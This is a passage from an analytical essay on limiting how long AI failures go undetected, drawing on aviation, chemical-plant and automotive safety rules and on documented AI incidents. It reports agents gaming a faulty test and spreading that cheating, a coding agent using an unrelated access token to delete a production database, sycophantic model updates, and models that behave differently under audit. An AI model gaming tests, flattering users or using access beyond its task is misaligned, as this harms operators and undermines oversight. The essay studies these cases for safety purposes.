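But this is mainly an argument against the occurrence rating, which a score without detectability would keep. For a similar reason, ISO/TR 24971 advises medical device manufacturers to concentrate on preventing systematic faults instead of estimating their risk, because there is no agreed method for putting a number on their probability. Detection is sometimes easier to measure than occurrence. The benefits agency can't know how often payroll companies will redesign their payslips, but it can test its caseworkers with planted errors.

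Khlaaf's alternative is a whole-system assessment based on a US military standard for system safety. It still needs a probability for each hazard, although Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody can quantify novel AI failures the way engineers quantify failures of control equipment. Methods from software safety don't solve this problem either, because many of them assume that engineers can infer what a system will do from how they built it, whereas the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

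More recent guidance for medical devices is less restrictive about the older tools. CEN's draft lets manufacturers use the risk-analysis techniques in ISO/TR 24971 for devices that use machine learning, and *ISO TR 24971 Guidance on Risk Management published* lists FMEA among those techniques. Tinkler, a member of the ISO 14971 working group, writes in ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025) that manufacturers may use any method of estimating risk but shouldn't rely on FMEA alone. FMEA covers only faults, but a device can also cause harm when it works as designed or when people misuse it. Khlaaf likewise describes FMEA as one part of a broader assessment, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

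The machine-learning supplement published in June 2026 (ISO, 2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it doesn't directly address the general-purpose models that concern Khlaaf most. For the devices it does cover, NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports that where monitoring matters to safety, manufacturers should now state in their risk plans how often they will check for drift and when they will return to an earlier version of the model. Monitoring is therefore a duty for these manufacturers, whether or not it changes the device's risk score.

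## The case for a separate limit on undetected time

Under the third position, the severity of a failure sets the tier, and the tier sets how long a failure may go undetected. A regulator could put both benefits agencies in the same tier, because a wrongly refused payment does the same harm at either, and give every agency in that tier two weeks to discover a failure. The second agency would probably comply already, because its caseworkers read every rejection, but the first, which re-reads five decisions a week, would have to add checks.

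A rule like this gives nobody a lower tier for good detection, so a safeguard can't cancel the requirement that created it. If the second agency reassigned its caseworkers, it would breach the limit and its tier would stay the same. The regulator also doesn't have to decide how much good detection makes up for a severe outcome. (FMEA-MSR compares detection with a deadline too, but turns the result into a rating.)

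### The accident behind the aviation rule

The main precedent comes from aviation. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Nobody had noticed the contamination, which was harmless by itself. Then a short circuit occurred, the reverser deployed in flight, and the crash killed 223 people.

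The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives this example in *System Safety Assessments* (2022), its proposal for new rules on hidden failures. The agency also found less serious cases in its records. In one, a switch for an engine's fire extinguisher had failed unnoticed, which would have mattered only if the engine had caught fire.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the final rule, defines a latent failure as one "that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The contaminated valve was a "significant" latent failure, which means one that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with another failure or event.

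The older rules were inadequate partly because they limited only the average risk across all flights of an aircraft model. Suppose a crash requires a hidden failure, present on one flight in 10,000, and a second failure that happens once in 100,000 flight hours. The average risk is one crash in a billion flight hours, which the FAA accepts. But on a flight that takes off with the hidden failure, the risk is one in 100,000 per hour, or 10,000 times the average. The FAA calls this the "specific risk".

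They also didn't require inspections for significant latent failures, although manufacturers commonly specified them. They set different standards for different systems, so a manufacturer that combined two systems could be unsure which standard applied.

### What the rule requires

The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), applies to new designs for airliners and other large aircraft. Like its predecessors, it requires worse outcomes to be rarer. It adds requirements for hidden failures, and these also become stricter as severity increases. The frequencies below come from the guidance.

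| Outcome | Highest acceptable frequency | Limits on hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as physical distress to passengers | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours | Mandatory inspections where necessary |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries or a few deaths | About 1 in 10 million | As above, and the manufacturer must eliminate the hidden failure or minimise how long it lasts |
| Catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | As above, with three further conditions if two failures are enough to cause the outcome |

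Section 25.1309(b)(4) sets the general rule that manufacturers must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical, for example by adding a sensor that alerts the crew. If they can't, they must minimise the time the failure stays hidden. The FAA prefers continuous monitoring. Its next choice is automatic self-tests or quick checks by the pilots, such as one before the first flight of the day. It calls periodic checks "undesirable" where reliable monitoring is practical.

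A manufacturer is exempt from this duty if its design would meet the frequency limits even with the hidden failure already present. The exemption incorporates the second position into the third, because a system that is safe enough without detection doesn't need a limit on undetected time.

Section 25.1309(b)(5) covers catastrophes that need only two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

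- it would be impractical to make the system tolerate more faults;
- once a hidden failure is present, the remaining failures would cause a catastrophe no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours; and
- the hidden failures that could combine with any given second failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The second condition limits the danger on a flight that takes off with a hidden failure, and the third limits the number of such flights.

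Where the calculations depend on inspections, Section 25.1309(e) requires the manufacturer to write the necessary ones into the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which bind the airlines that fly it. In the benefits case, an equivalent rule would make the caseworkers' review a condition of using the model, so a manager couldn't drop it to save money.

In aviation, severity depends partly on detection. The FAA lets analysts treat a failure as less severe if the crew can recognise it and act in time, though they must also consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all.

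### How the 1-in-1,000 limit works

To check a hidden failure against the limit, analysts multiply its failure rate by its exposure time:

*probability of a hidden failure ≈ failure rate × exposure time*

Exposure time runs from when a part is known to work until it is next known to work, normally the whole interval between inspections. Measuring it doesn't require estimating when the part failed, which helps because the onset of a hidden failure is usually unknown.

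If a part fails at a rate of one in a million per hour and mechanics inspect it every 500 hours, the probability that it fails between inspections is 0.0005, which is within the limit of 0.001. Inspecting it every 2,000 hours raises the probability to 0.002, twice the limit. The longest acceptable interval for this part is 1,000 hours.

An example in the FAA guidance shows why this limit is separate from the one on average risk. A part fails unnoticed four times in a million hours, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The second failure needed for a catastrophe is so rare that the two would coincide only about once in a billion flights. The average risk is acceptable, but the design still does not comply because the probability of the hidden failure, 0.004, is too high. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would lower that probability to 0.001, which is acceptable.

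The figure of 1 in 1,000 was based on what manufacturers had already achieved, not on a calculation of how much risk passengers should accept. Expert groups on flight controls and thrust reversers had each judged it a practical limit, and a later group found that hidden failures in existing safety analyses very rarely exceeded it. To set a limit for AI in the same way, a regulator would need similar analyses of deployed systems.

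The FAA originally proposed to apply the number to every significant latent failure unless a manufacturer could show that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even a hidden failure that needed three or four others to cause harm. The European version of the general duty had no such number, and several commenters asked the FAA to match it. In the final rule, the FAA kept the number as a binding limit only for catastrophes that need two failures. For other significant latent failures, meeting the number is one accepted way for a manufacturer to show it has minimised the hidden time. Another is to show that the failure can't stay hidden for more than one flight.

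The guidance also accepts longer intervals where frequent inspections could do harm. Mechanics who take apart a complex system beside the runway might introduce a new fault, so it may be safer to wait until the aircraft reaches a maintenance base.

### How often to test a protection

Chemical plants have a similar problem with emergency equipment. A valve that should close when the pressure gets too high may sit unused for years. If it sticks open, nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency.

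Suppose the valve fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every *T* hours. If λ*T* is small, it is roughly the chance that the valve fails between one test and the next. A failure is about equally likely at any point in that interval, so the valve will have been dead for *T*/2 hours on average when the test reveals it. The expected dead time per interval is λ*T* × *T*/2. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the share of time for which the valve doesn't work:

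*average probability that the protection is dead when needed ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2*

With a failure rate of two in a million per hour, the average probability that the safety system will fail when needed is 0.0088 with a yearly test (every 8,760 hours) and 0.0007 with a monthly test (every 730 hours). If the pressure gets too high once every ten years, an accident would happen on average about once in 1,100 years with yearly tests and once in 13,700 years with monthly ones.

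For the same failure rate and inspection interval, the FAA's method gives a figure twice as large as the plant's formula does. The FAA's figure is for the last flight before an inspection, when a hidden failure is most likely to be present, while the plant's is an average over the whole interval.

Either formula can convert a tier's allowed probability into a test interval. If a regulator allowed a probability of 1 in 100 in a middle tier, engineers would have to test this valve every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. A limit of 1 in 1,000 in the top tier would require a test every six weeks.

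### Hidden and immediate faults in cars

The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, assigns its tiers by severity, by how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and by how easily they could avoid the harm. The tier then sets targets for hidden faults, through what the standard calls the latent fault metric:

*latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all faults that are not dangerous on their own)*

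The suggested targets are at least 60% for tier B, 80% for tier C and 90% for tier D. If a steering system has 200 faults per billion hours that are not dangerous on their own, and 30 of them would be latent, its metric is 85%, which meets the target for tier C but not for tier D.

The metric is a share of faults, not a length of time, but it depends on time because a latent fault is one that neither the car nor the driver detects within a set interval. Running a test more often can therefore move faults out of the latent group.

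*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (2016) works through an example in electric power steering. If a chip sends too much current to the steering motor, the car could steer by itself. A safety mechanism compares the actual current with the expected current and cuts the power through a relay. If the relay were stuck closed, the driver would not notice that the protection was gone. The car therefore tests the relay at every start, or about once an hour on average.

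If the relay fails after passing the test, the next start will usually reveal the fault. But a fault that the test can't detect could last as long as the car, however often the driver starts it.

Faults that are dangerous on their own have a different limit, the fault tolerant time interval, within which the car must detect the fault and respond. To make setting this limit less subjective, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* proposes calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100, using factors such as the distance to other vehicles, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. Engineers introduce a fault and time how long the score takes to cross a threshold. The shortest time across all driving situations becomes the interval. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but two teams using the same one should get similar intervals.

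The benefits agency would need both kinds of limit. For the payslip failure, it would need a deadline, which it could set by feeding altered payslips to a test copy of the system and recording how soon the first family would miss a payment. For an unfilled reviewer's post, it would need a limit on how long the post can stay empty without anyone noticing.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

These calculations assume that engineers know the failure rates, that failures are independent and that tests find the faults. All three are less likely to hold for systems that learn from data.

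Engineers can estimate how often a relay sticks from the records of many similar relays, though the FAA warns that such data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. Software failures are even harder to estimate because they are systematic and, like the payslip failure, have no meaningful hourly rate.

Aviation doesn't apply the 1-in-1,000 calculation to software mistakes either. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible outcome, the more rigorous the process has to be. This transfers poorly to AI because, as Khlaaf points out, a model's design doesn't determine what it will learn. Engineers could verify every line of the benefits model's training code without discovering that the model can't read a new payslip.

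The monitoring around a model is easier to treat in this way, because much of it is ordinary software with a record of breakdowns. Suppose a monitoring script crashes twice a year, or about 2.3 times in 10,000 hours. To keep the probability of a hidden crash below 1 in 1,000, the script would have to be checked about every four hours. A second program could check it every minute using almost no computing power. In Wu's assistant, nobody noticed for a week that the script had stopped.

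Human reviewers don't have a reliable failure rate, and the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. Instead, manufacturers that rely on the crew have to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it and that they can act on it in time. An agency could run the same three checks for its caseworkers without estimating how often they make mistakes.

Independence is also doubtful. Suppose the agency buys a second model to check the first, and each misreads one new payslip layout in 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread about one layout in 400. But if both had learned from similar documents, they might fail on the same layouts, and both could misread close to one in 20. Analysts tend to overestimate independence even in hardware, according to *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO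 26262*.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule would work for AI without requiring failure rates. The agency's two models would count as one safeguard until somebody showed that they fail on different cases.

The assumption that tests find the fault matters most, because more frequent testing can't make up for a test that misses it. Suppose the plant's test reveals only 90% of the ways its valve can fail, and the other 10% stay hidden until engineers replace the valve after ten years:

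| Test interval | Test finds every fault | Test finds 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.0088 | 0.017 |
| Monthly | 0.0007 | 0.009 |

Switching from yearly to monthly testing cuts the probability that the valve won't work when needed by a factor of twelve if the test is perfect, but by less than a factor of two with the imperfect test. Audits of AI systems probably miss more than 10% of possible failures, and a model that behaves differently when tested could pass every audit.

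A check that can't reveal a fault also shouldn't end the exposure time, because nobody knows more about the system after it than before. By this rule, the empty checks in Wu's assistant would never have ended the exposure time, however often they passed.

### What a limit for AI would have to specify

A limit in days would also need to specify a chance of detection and a size of failure, because no agency can guarantee that it will find every failure by a certain date. A workable limit might require a 95% chance of finding a failure within a week if it affects at least 2% of decisions. The first benefits agency would then have to re-read about 150 of its 2,000 weekly decisions instead of five. If the limit covered failures that affect 0.2% of decisions, the agency would have to re-read more than 1,000. The size of failure that the limit covers can therefore affect the agency's workload as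 much as the deadline does.

The limit may also work better as a number of decisions than as a number of days. The FAA has analysts count exposure in flights when a part wears with each flight rather than each hour. If an AI system's exposure were counted in decisions, an agency with twice as many claims would have half as long to discover a failure.

When good data is lacking for a new kind of system, the FAA also lets manufacturers start with extra-cautious assumptions and lengthen the intervals between checks once experience in service supports it. An AI operator could likewise start with daily reviews and move to weekly ones if the results are good. But even a year of good results is weak evidence of how the system will perform with a new model or with changed inputs, such as a new payslip format. The operator should return to the shorter interval after either change.

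The general duty in section 25.1309(b)(4) avoids most of these problems because it contains no number. An AI rule could copy it almost directly by requiring operators to eliminate hidden failures where practical and otherwise to minimise how long they last. But somebody has to judge what is practical. The FAA makes that judgement for one aircraft design at a time, before approving it. A regulator responsible for thousands of AI deployments, many of which change every month, would probably need numbers for at least the most severe tier.

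### Scaling the monitoring of AI agents

The closest proposal for AI concerns agents, which act through digital tools instead of only producing text or images. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and either stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. Its authors come from universities, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. They would scale the monitoring with three factors:

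| Factor | Needs stronger monitoring | Needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Affects people's health or can alter critical code | Schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Moves money, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design enables it to do | Chooses and combines its own tools and keeps memories between sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with set tools |

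Like the aviation rule, the proposal requires more monitoring as the possible harm grows, and it doesn't reward good monitoring with a lower tier. Reversibility matters in addition to severity because it determines when detection comes too late, much as the fault tolerant time interval does. An agent might take only a second to send a payment to the wrong account or book a meeting room on the wrong day. A person can correct the booking an hour later, but the payment may be gone, so a monitor has to catch that mistake before the agent acts.

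Affordances partly reflect how hard an agent's failures are to detect. Partnership on AI includes them because failures in less constrained agents are more likely to be subtle or to spread from one step to the next. The difficulty of detection therefore affects how much monitoring an agent needs, but it is judged from the agent's design rather than from the operator's rating of its own checks.

The proposal is less precise than the aviation rule because its examples have no time limits and it gives no formula for combining the three factors. The benefits model, for instance, has high stakes and sends letters that can't be recalled, but it follows a fixed workflow, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about how closely to watch it.

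Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who respond to its alerts. A time limit could make this overload worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to flag almost everything. The FAA has manufacturers assess unwanted alerts as well as missing ones, and an AI rule would similarly need to limit the false alarm rate as well as the undetected time.

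## When a longer delay makes the harm larger

A limit on undetected time justifies its extra checks and false alarms only if finding a failure sooner prevents harm. Whether it does depends on what the failure does between onset and repair:

*expected yearly harm = onsets per year × (immediate harm + harm that builds up until detection and repair)*

Onsets per year, or occurrence, is how often the failure begins. Immediate harm is the harm the failure does before anyone could react. The last term adds up the harm from onset until it stops, so it covers both the detection latency and the time the operator needs to respond. Harm can be measured in people, money or hours of outage, as long as both harm terms use the same unit.

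*Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google guide to reliability targets, defines repair time as ending when users are happy again, even if the root cause has not been fixed.

Brown's formula for expected loss covers the special case in which a failure does no immediate harm and causes the same loss every day. Some other failures do more harm each day than the day before, and others do nearly all their harm in the first few seconds.

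### Steady harm

Suppose a failure begins twice a year, affects 500 people a day and does no immediate harm. If the operator discovers it after 3 days and stops it at once, it affects 2 × 500 × 3, or 3,000 people a year. If discovery takes 60 days, it affects 60,000.

Detection latency matters less if the response is slow. If the operator needs another 30 days to stop the failure, the totals become 33,000 and 90,000, so finding it twenty times sooner cuts the harm by less than two thirds. Once detection is that fast, the operator would gain far more from an off switch than from a faster monitor.

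Frauds that go undetected for longer tend to cause larger losses. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. A constant rate of loss could produce this 28-fold difference if, for example, the shorter frauds lasted three months and the longer ones seven years. But delay may not explain the whole difference, because people with access to more money may also be better placed to hide what they take.

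When harm accrues at a steady rate and the response is quick, halving the latency prevents as much harm as halving the number of onsets. This supports the first position, that a score should include detection alongside severity and occurrence, provided that detection is measured in days rather than rated from 1 to 10.

### Why severity depends on the delay

In the example above, each failure harms 1,500 people if the operator finds it in 3 days and 30,000 if the operator takes 60 days. A severity rating based on the number of people harmed already includes the delay, so multiplying it by the latency would count the delay twice.

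The daily harm also affects the latency, because larger failures are usually easier to notice. At the first benefits agency, where the model wrongly refuses 40 claims a week, the reviewer who re-reads five decisions a week takes a little over ten weeks on average to find a wrong refusal. By then the model has wrongly refused about 420 claims. If it wrongly refused 400 a week, the reviewer would find one in about a week and a half, after roughly 600 wrong refusals, so a tenfold increase in the weekly harm raises the total by less than half.

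An assessor who treated the two quantities as independent could multiply 400 refusals a week by the smaller failure's ten-week delay and predict about 4,200 wrong refusals, seven times too many.

### Growing harm

A failure can also spread to more people, or hurt the same people more as time passes. If the daily harm doubles every ten days, it is 8 times its starting level at day 30 and 64 times at day 60. The total after *T* days is:

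*total harm = starting daily harm × (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2<sup>T/10</sup> − 1)*

For a failure that affects 10 people a day at first, this gives:

| Days since onset | People affected per day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | about 140 |
| 30 | 80 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 320 | about 4,500 |
| 60 | 640 | about 9,100 |

Doubling the latency from 30 to 60 days multiplies the total harm by nine, whereas it would only double the total if the daily harm were constant. About half of the 60-day total falls in the last ten days. A slow response is therefore especially harmful, because it comes when the daily harm is highest.

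Statisticians have studied the same distinction in quickest change detection, the theory of how to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms. In its standard methods, each day of delay adds the same penalty. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes an alternative in which the penalty grows exponentially, as missed investment returns do when they compound. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) adds healthcare, power grids and communication networks as areas where the effects of delay may multiply.

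The same penalty can also describe harm that levels off if it is given a different setting. Real harm has to level off eventually, since no failure can keep doubling. At the benefits agency, the number of wrong refusals would stop rising once the model refused every valid claim.

While harm is growing, average latency predicts total harm poorly. Two failures that each last 30 days would together affect about 2,000 people. If one lasted 10 days and the other 50, the average would be the same, but they would affect about 4,600.

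Mistakes in estimating latency also matter more when harm accelerates. Brown advises engineers to aim for estimates within an order of magnitude, because most estimates rest on intuition and experience. Mistaking a 60-day latency for a 6-day one makes the estimated total harm ten times too small if harm occurs at a steady rate, but about 120 times too small if the rate doubles every ten days.

Harm that grows with delay is therefore a reason to prefer the third position, a separate limit on undetected time. A score based on typical latency gives too little weight to the occasional long delays that cause most of the damage, and a limit targets those delays directly.

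### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Harm can grow when AI agents working in teams copy one another's mistakes or misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if, for example, its code simply returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

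Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

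After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record didn't say whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82% if the record showed it had been accepted. An operator who steps in late may therefore face a problem that is both larger and harder to stop.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Switching to new agents may help more. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

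These experiments show that misconduct can spread between commercial models that were explicitly told not to cheat. They don't measure how fast it grows in any deployed system. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and how often a first cheat arises in deployed teams is still unknown. All the tasks were programming problems, each with one faulty test.

The networks ran for too few rounds to show whether cheating would have kept accelerating or levelled off. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule in every case, so the harm from the same delay could range from serious to almost none, depending on the model.

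Time in these networks is also measured in rounds of work rather than days. A deployed team of agents could finish several rounds before a person had read the results of the first, so a limit for such teams might be set in rounds or tasks, much as a limit for the benefits model might be set in decisions.

### Immediate harm

Some failures do their damage before any monitor could help. Cursor, an AI coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

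PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that first appeared on X. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That one command erased the live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds.

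Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and an instant alarm would have shortened it by ten minutes at most. Fast detection prevented almost none of the harm, but a detection rating of 1 would still make the deletion's risk priority number a tenth of that for an equally severe and frequent failure that nobody could notice.

Immediate, irreversible harm supports the second position, which leaves detection out of the score. The operator can reduce this harm only by making the failure rarer or less damaging, for instance by giving the agent a token that can't delete anything.

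Some of the harm in the PocketOS case came later, however. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. This part of the harm built up steadily, but it depended on how soon someone recovered the data, not how soon they noticed the loss.

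The loss was also reversible. Railway had separate off-site disaster backups and restored the data by Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive says the data was recovered within 30 minutes of the two companies' heads connecting. Crane knew about the deletion almost at once but could not reverse it, so much of the delay seems to have come from reaching someone who could use the backups.

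### Detection in time to act

Detection prevents harm only if someone can still intervene, and the operator can partly control how long that is possible. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The PocketOS agent instead used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that data deleted this way was gone permanently.

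After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window for undoing deletions to the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). This made early detection much more valuable. Before, a customer who noticed a deletion after an hour was no better off than one who noticed after a week, unless Railway could recover the data from its off-site copies. Now a customer who notices within an hour can undo the deletion, but one who notices after a week may be too late.

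An undo window therefore supports the third position, because it creates a deadline much like the fault tolerant time interval in cars. If a rule required operators to discover deletions within 24 hours, they would have another day to respond. A 72-hour rule would be useless, since an operator could comply and still miss the window.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same condition to far larger failures. They ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention could still work, and they distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from permanent losses. They analyse the problem conceptually and don't estimate how long intervention would remain possible.

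The chance to reverse a failure can expire without anyone noticing. Suppose a company keeps each daily backup for 30 days and an agent starts to corrupt its customer records. If the company finds out on day 20, it can still restore a clean copy. By day 40, every remaining backup contains corrupted records, so the damage is permanent.

A backup can also be broken before anyone needs it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error. The programme director attributed the loss to a failed backup system, and the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage.

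If the backup had stopped working before the deletion, that failure was a latent fault. Noticing the deletion sooner would not have brought the edit back, but testing the backup a week earlier might have saved it. So even when a failure causes immediate harm, it can be useful to limit how long faults go undetected in the safeguards that would make the damage reversible.

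## How long real AI failures have gone unnoticed

Public accounts of AI failures rarely give a detection latency. Companies usually publish the dates when a faulty change went live and when they reversed it, but not when someone able to act first knew about the problem. A few accounts include enough dates to narrow that down.

### Three days of flattery

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they realised something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Detection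 took about three days from the start of the rollout, and full repair took about five.

Strictly speaking, the failure began before the launch, when a small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users liked the new version.

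The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training for the update had used the same kind of ratings. OpenAI thinks such ratings can favour agreeable answers. If so, the flattery would have improved the test result.

### A month of misrouted requests

On 5 August 2025, a bug in Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed about three weeks later (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

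| Bug | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| A faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler error sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 August | 4 September | 10 |

The term "fixed" is also imprecise here. The routing correction didn't reach every platform until 18 September, 44 days after the bug began. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, listed two problems as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second problem had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

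Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The detection latency of the routing bug was a few days if measured to the first complaint, and roughly three weeks or more if measured to the start of the investigation. Whether Anthropic would have met a two-week limit could depend on which event counts as detection. The later date fits the usual definition better, because when the first complaints arrived, nobody who could fix the bug knew it existed.

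At first the bug affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which helps explain the delay. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, and complaints jumped. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. If the share averaged more than 3.2% over the last six days, and traffic was steady, the bug affected more requests in those six days than in the previous 24.

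Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software developer Mike Hearn, who thought this relied too much on evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

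In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the compiler error too. Engineers removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Counting from December would give a latency of more than eight months, but users got bad answers from the error for only about the last ten days of that period.

### Three changes to Claude Code

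Seven months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in 2026.

| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
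| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

These are times to repair, so they are upper limits on the detection latency.

The 34-day case may not have involved any detection latency. Anthropic lowered the setting on purpose, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, and it explained the change to users in the product, but it misjudged how they would feel about the trade-off. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. It reversed the decision after hearing from more customers.

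The second change introduced a bug. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasons for its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. If that week began when engineers started looking, they had noticed a problem within about eight days after it began.

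Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. A better reviewer could therefore have caught the bug before release, reducing the detection latency to zero.

The third change, the instruction to be brief, had shown no measured loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers already investigating the other complaints then removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, using a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The four-day repair reflects how hard they were already looking, and the same change might have lasted much longer in a quiet month.

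Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, before the second and third changes existed. Using that date as the first complaint for all three changes would give two of them a negative latency. To date each failure properly, an operator has to match complaints to causes, which it can usually do only after it knows the causes.

### When a warning looks harmless

OpenAI measured one fault months before understanding it. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had also noticed the model mentioning goblins and gremlins, and asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The results did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did not investigate further at the time.

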